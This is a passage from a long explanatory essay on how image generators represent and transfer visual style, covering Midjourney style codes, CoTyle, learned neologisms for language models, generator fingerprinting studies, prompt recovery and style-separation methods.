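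On its own, this does not solve Gwern's problem with DALL·E 2's variations, because CLIP's embedding of a picture covers its subject as well as its style. Developers of style tools have to find ways to suppress the subject. Midjourney does not publish its method, but according to its help page *Style Reference*, the feature copies qualities such as colours, medium, textures and lighting without copying objects or people. Users can set its strength from 0 to 1,000. If a style is difficult to achieve, Midjourney advises adding words that match the reference picture, so users may still need to describe a style even when they have an example.

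Midjourney lists six versions of the feature for version 7 of its generator, and each interprets reference images differently. One picture can yield several "styles" because the software has to select which aspects of the picture count. Wittgenstein raised the same difficulty with his sample of green.

### Styles by number

Midjourney users can also call up a style by adding "--sref" and a numeric code to the prompt. The generator then applies what Midjourney describes as a look from its internal style library. If the user types "random" instead of a number, the system picks a code and displays it, so the user can apply the same style to other subjects or share it. Users can mix codes and combine them with reference pictures.

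These codes largely solve the practical problem Gwern described, because they give people a label for requesting, discussing and reusing a look that has no name. But the label is less stable than an ordinary word. Midjourney warns that codes from before an update in version 7 may no longer produce the same styles unless the user selects the older model.

Users also cannot tell from the numbers what a style looks like. Tom's Guide's *7 amazing Midjourney styles to bring your AI images to life* reports that people believed there were hundreds of thousands of styles, and that even Midjourney was unsure how many there were or what each code represented. Midjourney now offers galleries of example images for the codes and a rough search by words such as "anime". Users cannot convert an uploaded picture into a code, but they can make a new code in Midjourney's Style Creator by picking and rejecting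 pictures in a grid.

Midjourney has not explained how the codes work. In *A Style is Worth One Code*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) built CoTyle, an open-source system that does something similar. They trained it in three stages.

The first stage produces a codebook, a fixed list of 1,024 entries, each with 64 numbers. A vision network divides a picture into 196 patches and describes each with a list of numbers, and the codebook replaces each list with one of its entries. The picture's style is then a sequence of 196 index numbers. Liu and colleagues trained the codebook on pairs of pictures, some in the same style and some in different styles. The main part of the loss for a pair is

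$$L = y\,(1-s)^2 + (1-y)\,\max(0,\; s-m)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the styles match and 0 if they don't, and $s$ is the cosine similarity between the codebook's version of the first picture and the original features of the second. A matching pair with a similarity of 0.6 has a loss of 0.4², or 0.16, which training reduces by making the two more alike. For a pair in different styles, the loss is zero unless the similarity exceeds the margin $m$. If $m$ is 0.2, a similarity of 0.6 again costs 0.16, and training pushes the pictures apart.

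In the second stage, Liu and colleagues trained an existing generator, Qwen-Image, to use the codebook. They gave it the style sequence of one picture and the caption of another in the same style, and trained it to produce the second picture. Copying objects from the first picture would help only if the second contained them too. The style information enters through the network that processes the prompt. When they fed it in alongside the image instead, the generator reproduced the red of a paper-cut picture but not its circular contours.

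At this point the system could only copy the style of an existing picture. In the third stage, the researchers trained another network on the index sequences of many pictures to predict each index from the ones before it. This network can generate new sequences that resemble those of real styles.

When a user enters a code, the program uses it as a random seed, the starting value for a formula that generates random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so the network always produces the same 196 indices, and the generator applies the same style to any prompt. Because the code is only a seed, there is no reason to expect codes 1001 and 1002 to produce similar styles.

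Between 5 and 10% of the codebook's entries appeared far more often than the rest, and they seemed to carry little style. Sequences made only of them produced nearly the same images as the generator did with no style information. Liu and colleagues therefore made the program choose these entries less often. Without this correction, most codes produced images that looked like photographs.

They could also blend two styles by combining indices from both sequences, and it made little difference which positions they took from each. In this respect, CoTyle's sequences resemble a Gram matrix, which also records what occurs in a picture but not where.

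To evaluate the system, the researchers generated four pictures for each of 500 random codes and compared them with 500 pictures from Midjourney's website. They measured similarity using the style descriptor by Somepalli and colleagues. Consistency is the average similarity between pictures with the same code, and diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between pictures with different codes.

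| System | Consistency | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| CoTyle | 0.601 | 0.776 |
| Midjourney | 0.473 | 0.809 |

Pictures from different CoTyle codes had an average similarity of 0.224, which is 0.377 lower than for pictures from the same code. For Midjourney, the difference was 0.282. By this measure, CoTyle's codes reproduce a style more consistently, while Midjourney's cover a slightly wider range of styles. Liu and colleagues suggest that their training set was too narrow to match Midjourney's diversity.

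The comparison depends on a descriptor that may reflect subject matter as well as style. If the pictures that shared a Midjourney code had more varied subjects than those that shared a CoTyle code, that alone would have lowered Midjourney's consistency score. The scores also don't support the researchers' claim that the codes create novel styles. Diversity measures how much the codes differ from one another, so a system that reproduced 500 very different existing styles would also score well.

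CoTyle can also take a reference picture instead of a code. With a picture, it scored 0.579 for similarity to the reference, slightly ahead of the best of five other methods, InstantStyle, which scored 0.575.

### What fits into 32 bits

XenCreate's *Explore New Styles with Midjourney Style Random Feature* gives 4226475813 as an example of a Midjourney code. This is slightly below $2^{32}$ (4,294,967,296), the number of values that 32 binary digits can represent. Midjourney's documentation does not state the range, but if codes run up to that limit, choosing one conveys 32 bits of information. If there are only about 500,000 distinct styles, choosing among them conveys about 19 bits, and many codes must produce almost the same look.

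Other ways of specifying a style take up much more space. The sizes below are uncompressed:

| What the user keeps | Bits |
|---|---|
| A style code below $2^{32}$ | 32 |
| The text "Georges Seurat", at 8 bits per character | 112 |
| CoTyle's 196 indices | 1,960 |
| A learned token of 768 numbers, at 16 bits each | 12,288 |
| A rank-4 change to one table of 1,024 by 1,024 weights, at 16 bits per number | 131,072 |
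| A reference picture of 256 by 256 pixels | 1,572,864 |

Choosing one of 1,024 codebook entries takes 10 bits, so specifying a full CoTyle sequence takes 1,960 bits. A 32-bit code can't hold that much, so it can only select one of about four billion sequences that the style network can generate, out of $2^{1960}$ possible sequences. The network's weights supply the rest of the information in the sequence, and the codebook and generator supply what is needed to turn it into strokes and colours.

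The code is like a library shelf number, which can lead a reader to a book without containing any of its text. "A style is worth one code" is therefore true only for someone who has the generator. An artist's name also points to a style without describing it, but a person may have seen the artist's pictures. The larger items in the table contain more information about the style itself, though even a learned token is useless without the model it was made for.

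### New words for machine concepts

Gwern considered nameless styles as a problem for people who want to make pictures. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make a similar argument about AI in general. They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has concepts that the other lacks, and even shared concepts probably differ on close inspection. They also argue that understanding and controlling a machine both depend on communicating such concepts. They conclude that people need neologisms, or new words, for the concepts that existing vocabulary does not cover.

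Their best examples come from games. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, and people still don't understand the general idea behind the move. Other researchers later extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

Hewitt and colleagues think words are useful because they are neither too detailed nor too general. A full list of a network's calculations is exact but impossible to follow, while a broad summary of its behaviour leaves out too much. A new word can also be combined with old ones in a sentence, and it may discourage people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as a familiar human one. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues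 would give it a new label as a reminder that it may differ from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet discovered.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any concept by combining existing words into longer descriptions. But they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other ideas. Without the word "house", for instance, it would be difficult to form "houseboat". On this view, new words are mainly a convenience, which is a more modest claim than the paper's title suggests.

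Their proof of concept is close to textual inversion but uses language models. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open model from Google, and froze everything except that word's embedding. Each training example had a request containing the word, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Training adjusted the embedding to make the preferred answer more likely. They tried this with three concepts:

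- **Length.** They replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. The original model never met these limits on the test questions, but many more answers did with the new word.
- **Variety.** Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, repeatedly. Random guessing finds the right number within 10 tries 69% of the time, but Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that its chance was only about 20% after 100 tries. A word trained to produce varied answers raised this substantially.
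- **Quality as Gemma rates it.** Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word to favour those it scored highly. "Extremely" plus the new word produced answers that Gemma scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average. "Extremely not" plus the word gave 3.2, though the training had never included a negation.

Length and variety are human concepts that already have names, so those tests show only that a learned word can control a model more reliably than an ordinary instruction. The third test used one of the model's own concepts, and the effect was smaller. The researchers could see that the preferred answers were effusive and many of the worst were refusals, which begins to describe what the word means.

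### Asking a model what its new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether a model could explain such a word. They trained words for seven simple concepts in a small version of Gemma 3, using 2,100 examples for each. Then they asked the model for synonyms, or what kind of answer the word called for. The examples never described the concept, but when asked about a word for deliberately incorrect answers, Gemma described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

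Such an explanation could be made up, so the researchers replaced the new word with the explanation and checked whether the model's answers changed in the same way, a test they called plug-in evaluation. An explanation's score is the fraction it closes of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples. For the one-sentence concept, normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the examples averaged 1.2, a gap of 41.7. An explanation that brought the average down to 22 would score 20.9/41.7, or about half.

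Averaged over the seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap. Paragraph-long explanations, which another model condensed from Gemma's answers to 12 questions, closed 83%. A single existing word usually worked much less well. The first synonym Gemma gave closed only 25% of the gap, and the best one 39%.

Some of the individual results behind the average are odd. One concept was using the word "like" very often. A person could explain this in one short sentence, but Gemma's explanation closed only 32% of the gap, compared with 103% for the learned word. For the concept of incorrect answers, Gemma's explanation closed 127% of the gap, but it was an instruction to give answers such as single random words or strings of characters. These may score highly for wrongness, but they differ from the deliberately incorrect answers in the training examples. Plug-in evaluation measures whether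 an explanation has the right effect on the score, so an inaccurate explanation can still do well.

In an informal test, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, and its list included "lack". When they then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work on models but make no sense to people as synonyms.

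The researchers also tried a concept with no everyday name, which was answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. The small model produced such answers 67% of the time with a learned word, an embedding fitted to many examples, and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt, even though examples are often the best way to explain something to a person.

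### Using a word without understanding it

A person can use a new word successfully without understanding it. Somebody who types 4226475813 into Midjourney may get exactly the look they want without knowing anything about that look until the picture appears. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim distinguish between referring to a concept concisely and understanding it, and claim only that new words solve the first problem. They add that a word is most helpful when the concept is just beyond what people already grasp, which is why researchers taught AlphaZero's concepts to champions.

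"Lack" is a familiar word, but a user who noticed that it produced short answers could rely on it every day and still be wrong about why it worked. The same may be true of familiar words in image prompts. If "nervous" reliably produced thin, broken lines, an artist might conclude that the generator had learned what critics mean by a nervous drawing, when it had only linked the word to that kind of line.

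A style code can still help people understand a style. Anyone with the right version of the generator can use the code to produce a harbour, an orchard and a portrait in the same style, then compare them with pictures made with another code. The range of subjects makes it easier to tell style from subject than it would be with a painter whose surviving works all show harbours. Someone who studies 40 such pictures may learn to recognise the style in a new one, and by Goodman's standard they would then have grasped it.

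## How much of a style survives being put into words

To measure what descriptions of a style leave out, researchers can show a judge pictures from several sources, record how often the judge names the right source, and repeat the test with descriptions in place of the pictures. If accuracy drops, the descriptions have lost something that distinguished the sources. Image generators suit this test better than painters because several generators can depict the same thing thousands of times, so differences between their pictures can't come from what they were asked to depict.

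### The look a generator uses by default

A generator's house style is the look it gives images when the prompt requests no particular style. Goree's *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?* describes a Midjourney picture made from one such prompt, "armadillo". The animal stands in the centre, the borders between foreground, background and sky split the picture almost exactly into thirds, the lighting is inconsistent, the colours are muted yellows and blues, and even the dirt looks clean. Goree also compares an average of many Midjourney images with an average of real photographs. The top third of the Midjourney average is blue around the edges, while the top third of the photographic average is not.

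Goree attributes the smoothness to diffusion, which he thinks removes small imperfections along with the noise. This can only be part of the explanation, because training also rewards a network for restoring whatever grain the original picture had. He also points to the training data. Stable Diffusion learned from images chosen for their predicted appeal to users, which favours a popular kind of photography.

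His description needs few technical terms, so house styles can be partly put into words. But many postcards also have centred subjects, clean surfaces and muted colours, and a reader could not use these traits to tell Midjourney's pictures from another generator's.

### Four generators, the same prompts

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, tested whether such differences exist and how much of them captions convey. They gave 1,000 prompts, such as "a photo of tench, which is also known as Tinca tinca", to four leading open generators: HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. Each generator made four pictures per prompt, 16,000 in all.

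The researchers then trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to identify which generator made each picture. They trained it on pictures from 800 of the prompts and tested it on pictures from the other 200, where its accuracy was 100.00%, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the labels before training, accuracy fell to about 26%, so the original result did not come from an accidental pattern in the data.

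The differences remain detectable even in severely damaged pictures. A newly trained ResNet-50 still scored 84.74% when every picture was shrunk to two by two pixels. It scored between 92% and 99% when the pictures were cut into small squares and the squares were shuffled, depending on the size of the squares.

A small network given only 38 texture measurements per picture scored 99.76%. Eight of these measurements summarise how the grey levels of nearby pixels are related. One of the eight is based on contrast, the average squared difference between neighbours. In a row of pixels with grey levels 1, 1, 3 and 3, the squared differences are 0, 4 and 0, so the contrast is 1.33. A row with levels 1, 3, 1 and 3 contains the same greys but has a contrast of 4. Another 28 measurements count small patterns, defined by which points around each pixel are at least as bright as the pixel itself. The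 last two measure how varied the brightness is within small neighbourhoods. Like a Gram matrix, these measurements capture what occurs together but little about where it occurs.

The same measurements worked on commercial services. Peng and colleagues collected pictures from GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, Gemini Nano Banana 2.1 and Grok Imagine Image 2.0. The texture network scored 98.33% after training on 157 pictures from each service.

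### What people see, and what captions convey

People found the task much harder. Each of 69 participants saw nine pictures from each of two open generators, labelled only Set A and Set B, and then sorted ten new pictures. They averaged 62.61%, where guessing would give 50%. ResNet-50 averaged 99.99% on the same pairs of generators after training on 3,200 pictures per generator. When it was trained on only ten pictures per generator, its accuracy in choosing among the four generators fell to 60.96%, so the participants probably did worse partly because they had less practice.

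Another 61 people did the same test with the hint "Please focus on comparing the images in terms of style, texture, and background" on every question. They averaged 71.64%, which was 9.03 percentage points more than the group without the hint (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 13.3). With the hint, scores were 12 points higher for the pair FLUX.2 and HunyuanImage but slightly lower for HunyuanImage and Qwen-Image, with about ten people in each group for each pair. The hint directs the attention of someone already looking at the pictures, as critics do in Sibley's account, without describing any generator's style.

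To test descriptions, Peng and colleagues asked three fairly small vision-language models (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.1V) to describe each picture's overall visual style and atmosphere in one or two sentences. A simple program then predicted the picture's generator from the words, word pairs and short letter sequences in each caption, giving more weight to those that were rare across captions. It scored 68.78% with GLM-4.1V's captions and about 66% with the others. Captions about the background gave slightly better results, with a best score of 71.78%.

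The program's most useful words give some idea of the house styles. For all three captioners, "smooth" pointed to FLUX.2, "dreamy" to HunyuanImage, and "dark" and "green" to Qwen-Image. HiDream had no word that appeared for all three, but its lists included "brick" and "window". These words describe what is in the picture, even though the captioners had instructions to focus on how it looked, so part of the score for style comes from content.

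The style captions also depended more on the prompts. When the researchers tested the same classifiers on pictures made from different prompts, such as "a bottle is in water", the scores for style captions fell to between 55% and 60%, while the texture network still scored 99.07%.

Accuracy is easier to compare across these tests after an adjustment for chance. If $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, the rescaled score is

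$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

The best style captions gave an accuracy of 68.78%, compared with 25% for guessing. A judge who knew the answer 58.4% of the time and guessed otherwise would get the same accuracy, since (0.6878 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 0.584.

| What the judge received | Judge | Options | Accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | ResNet-50 | 4 | 100.00% | 100% |
| 38 texture measurements | small network | 4 | 99.76% | 99.7% |
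| Pictures of 2 by 2 pixels | ResNet-50 | 4 | 84.74% | 79.7% |
| Background captions, best result | word-based program | 4 | 71.78% | 62.4% |
| Style captions, best result | word-based program | 4 | 68.78% | 58.4% |
| Whole pictures and the hint | 61 people | 2 | 71.64% | 43.3% |
| Whole pictures | 69 people | 2 | 62.61% | 25.2% |

A score can be high because one obvious difference between the styles survives in the caption, even if everything else about them is lost. These figures therefore don't mean that 58% of a style survives.

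Rescaling also doesn't make the two-way and four-way tests equivalent. Suppose a judge can always tell generators A and B from C and D, but can't tell A from B or C from D. In the four-way test, the judge is right half the time, which rescales to 33%. In the two-way test, the judge is always right on four of the six pairs and guesses on the other two, for an average of 83%, which rescales to 67%. The same judge therefore scores twice as high in the two-way test, so the participants would probably have scored even lower with four options.

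### Whether a fingerprint is a style

A feature that identifies a generator may have little to do with style as art historians use the word. Goodman excluded pigment chemistry from a painter's style, even though it can identify the painter. The 38 texture measurements may be closer to pigment chemistry than to brushwork, particularly where a viewer can't see the difference.

Peng and colleagues also found differences of the kind critics discuss. HunyuanImage tends to use a wider field of view, and Qwen-Image makes its main object larger than the others do. These traits, along with haze, warmth and darkness, recur across subjects, and a viewer can learn to notice them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace the differences to one component, because each label covers a whole product, including its training data, architecture and any processing of the finished image. But ResNet-50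 still scored 100.00% when they passed every picture through the same compression network, so the differences are unlikely to be only fragile traces from the final step of generation.

If people can't see most of what ResNet-50 uses, the gap between 100% and 68.78% could exist even if the captions described everything visible about the style. The word-based program did better with captions than people did with the pictures, although it had learned from 12,800 captions. The experiment therefore doesn't include a case where people reliably saw a difference in style that the captions failed to convey.

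### Whether the captioner or the language is at fault

Captions can also fail because of who writes them and what they are asked to describe. Nagarajan (2026), in *CANVAS*, had three vision-language models describe 50 well-known artworks for people who are blind or have low vision. The prompt asked for colours, textures, mood and atmosphere in at most 90 words. All 150 descriptions mentioned colour, but only 16 to 18% used layout words such as "left" or "background". The prompt had not asked for layout, though English has plenty of words the models could have used to describe it.

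Peng and colleagues' instructions for style captions likewise didn't ask about texture, viewpoint or the size of the main object, though these differ between the generators. In their results, pictures of only two by two pixels were enough for 84.74% accuracy, well above the best captions. Such a picture contains twelve colour values, roughly the average colour of each quarter. Those values would fit on one line, so the captions missed information that a very brief text can hold. However, few readers would picture much from twelve numbers, and ordinary colour words might be too coarse to replace them.

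*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the monkey visual system, uses a more demanding captioning method. Gemini 3.0 Pro is prompted to write a paragraph detailed enough to recreate the image from the words alone, including precise shades, materials, distances and proportions. To check the paragraph, another model generates a new image from it, and a program compares the new image's embedding with the original's. Such captions would be a fairer test of how much of a house style language can convey.

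### From captions back to pictures

Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, tested whether a model's captioning style can still be detected in pictures generated from its captions. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o to describe the same 10,000 images at three levels of detail. A text classifier identified which model had written a caption with 99.70% accuracy. They then generated pictures from the captions and trained an image classifier to identify the model behind each one. Its highest accuracy was 49.85%, for pictures by FLUX.1-schnell, where chance is 33.3%. On a scale where chance is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%, the score drops from 99.6% for captions to 24.8% for pictures.

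People also recognized captioners more accurately from their captions than from pictures. After seeing 50 examples, fifteen participants identified a caption's author 78.37% of the time. Another fifteen correctly matched pictures to captioners 41.63% of the time.

GPT-4o often used "image depicts" and Gemini used "overall impression", phrases that help identify the captioner but could never appear in a picture. Tao and colleagues removed this phrasing by reducing each caption to keywords. The text classifier still scored 92.86%, but the image classifier scored only 43.22% on pictures generated from the keywords. The captioners therefore also differed in what they mentioned, and most of those differences did not show up in the pictures either.

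Colour and texture seem to account for part of the loss. Gemini's captions averaged 5.2 basic colour words, such as "red", and 1.3 more specific ones, compared with 2.1 and 0.3 for GPT-4o. Gemini also used many more specific words for texture. Tao and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5 rank the captions by detail, and it put Gemini's first 84% of the time. But GPT-5 ranked the pictures made from Gemini's captions as no more detailed than the others. Tao and colleagues show that the generator did not always follow explicit instructions. A caption that specified a high angle produced a view at eye level, and phrases such as "dark blue" and "textured cap" often had no reliable effect.

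They also checked whether the loss happens when the text encoder processes the caption. A simple classifier identified the captioner from the embeddings 94.14% of the time for CLIP and 99.74% for T5, another widely used encoder. Most of the information that identifies the captioner is therefore still in the embeddings, so the loss must come later. This doesn't prove that the embeddings represent each shade and texture accurately, since the classifier may have relied on other differences.

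The low score for pictures is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three captioners described the same image. If their captions were accurate and complete and the generator followed them perfectly, the three pictures would all resemble the original and nobody could tell them apart. The mistakes with angles and colours are better evidence that the generator failed to follow the captions. The generators are also old (2022 to 2024). The Stable Diffusion versions normally process only the first 77 words or word fragments of a prompt, so the end of a long caption had no effect on them.

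### What fills the gaps

When a prompt leaves something open, the generator has to fill it in, usually in its default style. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) points out that text holds less detail than an image, so a generator can keep adding details that fit the words. In one example, a program turned the prompt "a happy day" into a picture, captioned the picture, used the caption as the next prompt, and repeated the process. The pictures drifted from a wedding shoot to a generic walk in a garden, though each still showed a happy day.

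A detailed description doesn't prevent this drift. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) follows a loop in which GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and DALL-E 3 made the pictures. The loop started with a child playing with a frisbee on a beach. GPT-4o described the clothing, colours and setting in detail, but the child had disappeared by the fifth picture. From the seventh, the pictures showed groups of people gathered under a multicoloured sky, and they eventually became psychedelic art with a mandala above the crowd.

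Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau ran many loops from very different starting prompts. In each round, Stable Diffusion XL made a picture and LLaVA, a vision-language model, described it to produce the next prompt, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025). The loops settled on a small set of looks. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) lists atmospheric cityscapes, grandiose buildings and pastoral landscapes among them. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* adds that the pattern held with four generators, four captioners, longer prompts and more randomness. In the longest loops, the pictures became consistent after around 100 rounds, but some switched to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. Hintze mostly blames the training data, which over-represents what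 people like to photograph.

These loops exaggerate how much a single translation loses, because each caption describes a picture that has already drifted. They also settle on particular subjects as much as on particular styles.

### Recovering a prompt from a picture

A program can search for whatever text makes a generator reproduce a picture, rather than text that describes the picture to a reader. Yuxin Wen and colleagues introduced an influential early method, PEZ, in 2023. It adjusts the embeddings of a few words to bring CLIP's embedding of the text closer to its embedding of the picture, and it repeatedly replaces each word's embedding with that of the nearest word or word fragment in the vocabulary. PEZ has to end with text that somebody can type, unlike textual inversion, which can use any list of numbers.

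Text that can be typed isn't always readable. *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* includes a recovered prompt that starts "Oblogged clegg pulls paleo jaredbroccoli". A reader might guess that the picture shows food, but little else. Such a prompt can still work on a model, just as the word "lack" can produce short answers without describing them to a person.

Later methods reproduce pictures more closely. *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (2023) optimises the prompt for the diffusion model itself. On everyday photographs, its pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.77 to the originals, compared with 0.72 for PEZ. *PROMPTMINER* (2025) reports 0.958 with FLUX.1 dev on prompts about everyday scenes, and 0.921 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on Lexica, a collection of prompts and pictures from users. The studies used different generators and pictures, so the rise is only a rough sign of progress.

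Researchers also began to measure readability. *EDITOR* (2025) scores recovered prompts by the similarity of the pictures and by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. Plain captions have an advantage here. *Regeneration Based Training-free Attribution of Fake Images Generated by Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found that captions from BLIP, an ordinary captioning model, were closer to the wording of the original prompts than PEZ's results.

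High similarity in these tests doesn't show that words can capture every style. CLIP similarity depends heavily on what a picture depicts. Also, if a generator made the original picture from a prompt, we know that some text can produce a similar picture, and the generator adds its house style even if the text doesn't describe it. There may be no such text for a painting by Krog.

### Thirty-two words for a style

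*MegaStyle* offers better evidence that descriptions can convey a style. The researchers needed many sets of pictures, each with a single style but varied content. They had the captioner Qwen3-VL describe the style of about two million pictures in 32 words each. Its instructions were to name an overall style, such as "watercolor illustration", then describe the colours, light, medium, texture and brushwork, including the width, direction and edges of the strokes, without mentioning any recognisable subject. After removing duplicates and balancing the collection, they kept 170,000 style descriptions. The image generator Qwen-Image then combined each description with eight different subjects to make about 1.4 million pictures.

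To test whether the results were consistent, MegaStyle made 32 pictures from each of 2,400 other descriptions, then checked how often a picture's nearest neighbour came from the same description. By chance, this would happen about 0.04% of the time. It happened 45.60% of the time with the style descriptor by Somepalli and colleagues, and 88.46% with an encoder trained on MegaStyle's own pictures.

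The words after the name of the style must have contributed to this. The 2,400 descriptions covered 800 overall styles, an average of three per style. If Qwen-Image had responded only to the name, even a perfect encoder would have picked the right description only about a third of the time. So in this generator, a few words about colour, light and brushwork produce distinct and repeatable looks.

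The same 2,400 descriptions were much less effective in FLUX. The success rate of MegaStyle's encoder fell to 22.70% on FLUX's pictures. That encoder was trained on Qwen-Image's pictures, which may explain part of the drop. But the descriptor by Somepalli and colleagues was not trained on them, and its rate also fell, from 45.60% to 14.16%. FLUX must have made pictures that were less consistent within a description, less distinct between descriptions, or both. How much of a style a description conveys therefore depends on the generator.

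Pictures can also be consistent with one another without matching the style the captioner described. *MegaStyle* shows a few reproductions that resemble their originals, in ink painting and 3D rendering for example, but acknowledges that some stylistic detail is inevitably lost. It reports that captioners tended to describe texture, brushwork and medium vaguely, and had difficulty with uncommon styles. It suggests that more specific instructions would help with the vagueness. Without such instructions, a captioner might reduce Krog's thick strokes to "expressive impasto", and Qwen-Image could depict a hundred subjects in a consistent impasto that does not resemble hers.

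## Finding and separating style inside the generator

A generator that imitates a painter's strokes must represent them internally, even if no caption describes them. Researchers have looked for the layers that encode a style, and some have tried to split styles into parts that a person can name.

### Which layers carry a style

Activation patching is a common way to find the layers responsible for an effect. Suppose a researcher runs a generator once with "a harbour by Hanne Krog" and once with "a harbour", then repeats the second run with one layer's activations copied from the first. If thick strokes appear, that layer's activations are enough to produce them. According to *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), work by Samyadeep Basu and others has traced the meaning of a prompt to the cross-attention layers. The self-attention layers, where parts of the image exchange information,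 deal more with layout.

In 2024, Basu and colleagues reported that a small fraction of the layers controls attributes such as style. They found them by giving a few cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. Also in 2024, Yarden Frenkel and colleagues identified one block of layers in Stable Diffusion XL that mainly affects content and another that mainly affects style. Their method, B-LoRA, fits a LoRA to just those two blocks using a single picture, producing one small set of weights for the picture's content and another for its style. A user can combine the style weights from a harbour picture by Krog with the content weights from a photograph of a giraffe.

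Some styles involve many more layers than others. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) examines PixArt-α, a generator with 28 blocks of layers. It withholds information about the artist from selected blocks and scores the resulting pictures with the style descriptor by Somepalli and colleagues. For about 80% of the artists, four blocks accounted for the style. Picasso typically needed six to eight, and Van Gogh around twelve. Picasso is famous too, so fame alone can't explain why Van Gogh's style is spread across so many blocks.

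These experiments show where information about a style enters the image, but not that any block contains something like a description of the style. A block that receives the name "Krog" may only pass on a signal that later blocks turn into thick strokes. Removing a style's name may not remove the style, since other words or example pictures may activate the same features.

### Subtracting the subject

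If one block handles both Krog's strokes and her fog, finding that block does not separate them. In *StyleDecoupler*, Jia, Zhang and Zhou (2026) try to separate style from content by subtraction, using embeddings of finished pictures rather than a generator's activations. They reason that CLIP's embedding of a picture reflects both content and style, while the embedding from DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, reflects mostly content. They can therefore use DINOv2 to estimate the content to subtract.

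The two networks use different coordinates, so Jia and colleagues first trained DINOv2 further to match CLIP's. They also had GPT-4o write one description of each picture's style and another of its content. Adding CLIP's embedding of the picture to its embedding of the style description gives a list $s$. Adding the DINOv2 embedding to the content description's gives a list $c$. After scaling both to length 1, the method removes part of $c$ from $s$:

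$$s_{pure} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(s - \alpha\,(s\cdot c)\,c\big), \qquad \alpha = \max(0,\; 1 - s\cdot c)$$

$s\cdot c$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists, and "Norm" means scaling the result back to length 1. If $c$ is (1, 0) and $s$ is (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The method subtracts 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 from the first number in $s$, leaving (0.36, 0.8), or about (0.41, 0.91) after scaling. The similarity to the content falls from 0.6 to about 0.41.

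The factor $\alpha$ keeps the subtraction partial, because Jia and colleagues wanted to preserve some of the natural link between style and subject. It also makes the method remove least when the two are most alike. At a similarity of 0.9, the method subtracts only 0.09. If a painter shows only foggy harbours, it would probably leave most of the fog in place.

On WikiArt, the method's nearest neighbour for a picture was correct 63.6% of the time, compared with 58.4% for CLIP alone and 63.1% for the descriptor by Somepalli and colleagues. The method had a clearer advantage on WeART, a new collection of about 280,000 works with better coverage of Chinese painting, children's illustration and digital art, scoring 70.3% against 66.8% for CLIP and 60.2% for the descriptor. On Chinese art, the descriptor scored 37.8% and CLIP 52.5%, so studies that use the descriptor to score imitations may be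 unreliable for styles unlike those in its training data.

The subtraction accounts for less of the improvement than the theory suggests. On WikiArt, adding GPT-4o's written descriptions to CLIP's embedding raised the score from 58.4% to 62.1%, while using the DINOv2 reference without descriptions raised it to 60.8%. So the method isolates style partly by describing it in words. DINOv2 is also an imperfect reference for content. On its own, it found the right match 40.0% of the time on WikiArt, and some of that success may come from style.

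### How a sparse autoencoder works

StyleDecoupler produces one list of numbers for a whole style, which nobody can read. A sparse autoencoder tries to break such a list into recognisable parts. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding or activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary itself:

1. It receives an embedding $x$, such as CLIP's 1,280 numbers for a picture.
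2. Its encoder calculates a strength for every dictionary entry.
3. It keeps the largest strengths and sets the others to zero.
4. Its decoder multiplies each remaining entry, which is itself a list of 1,280 numbers, by its strength and adds the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ small.

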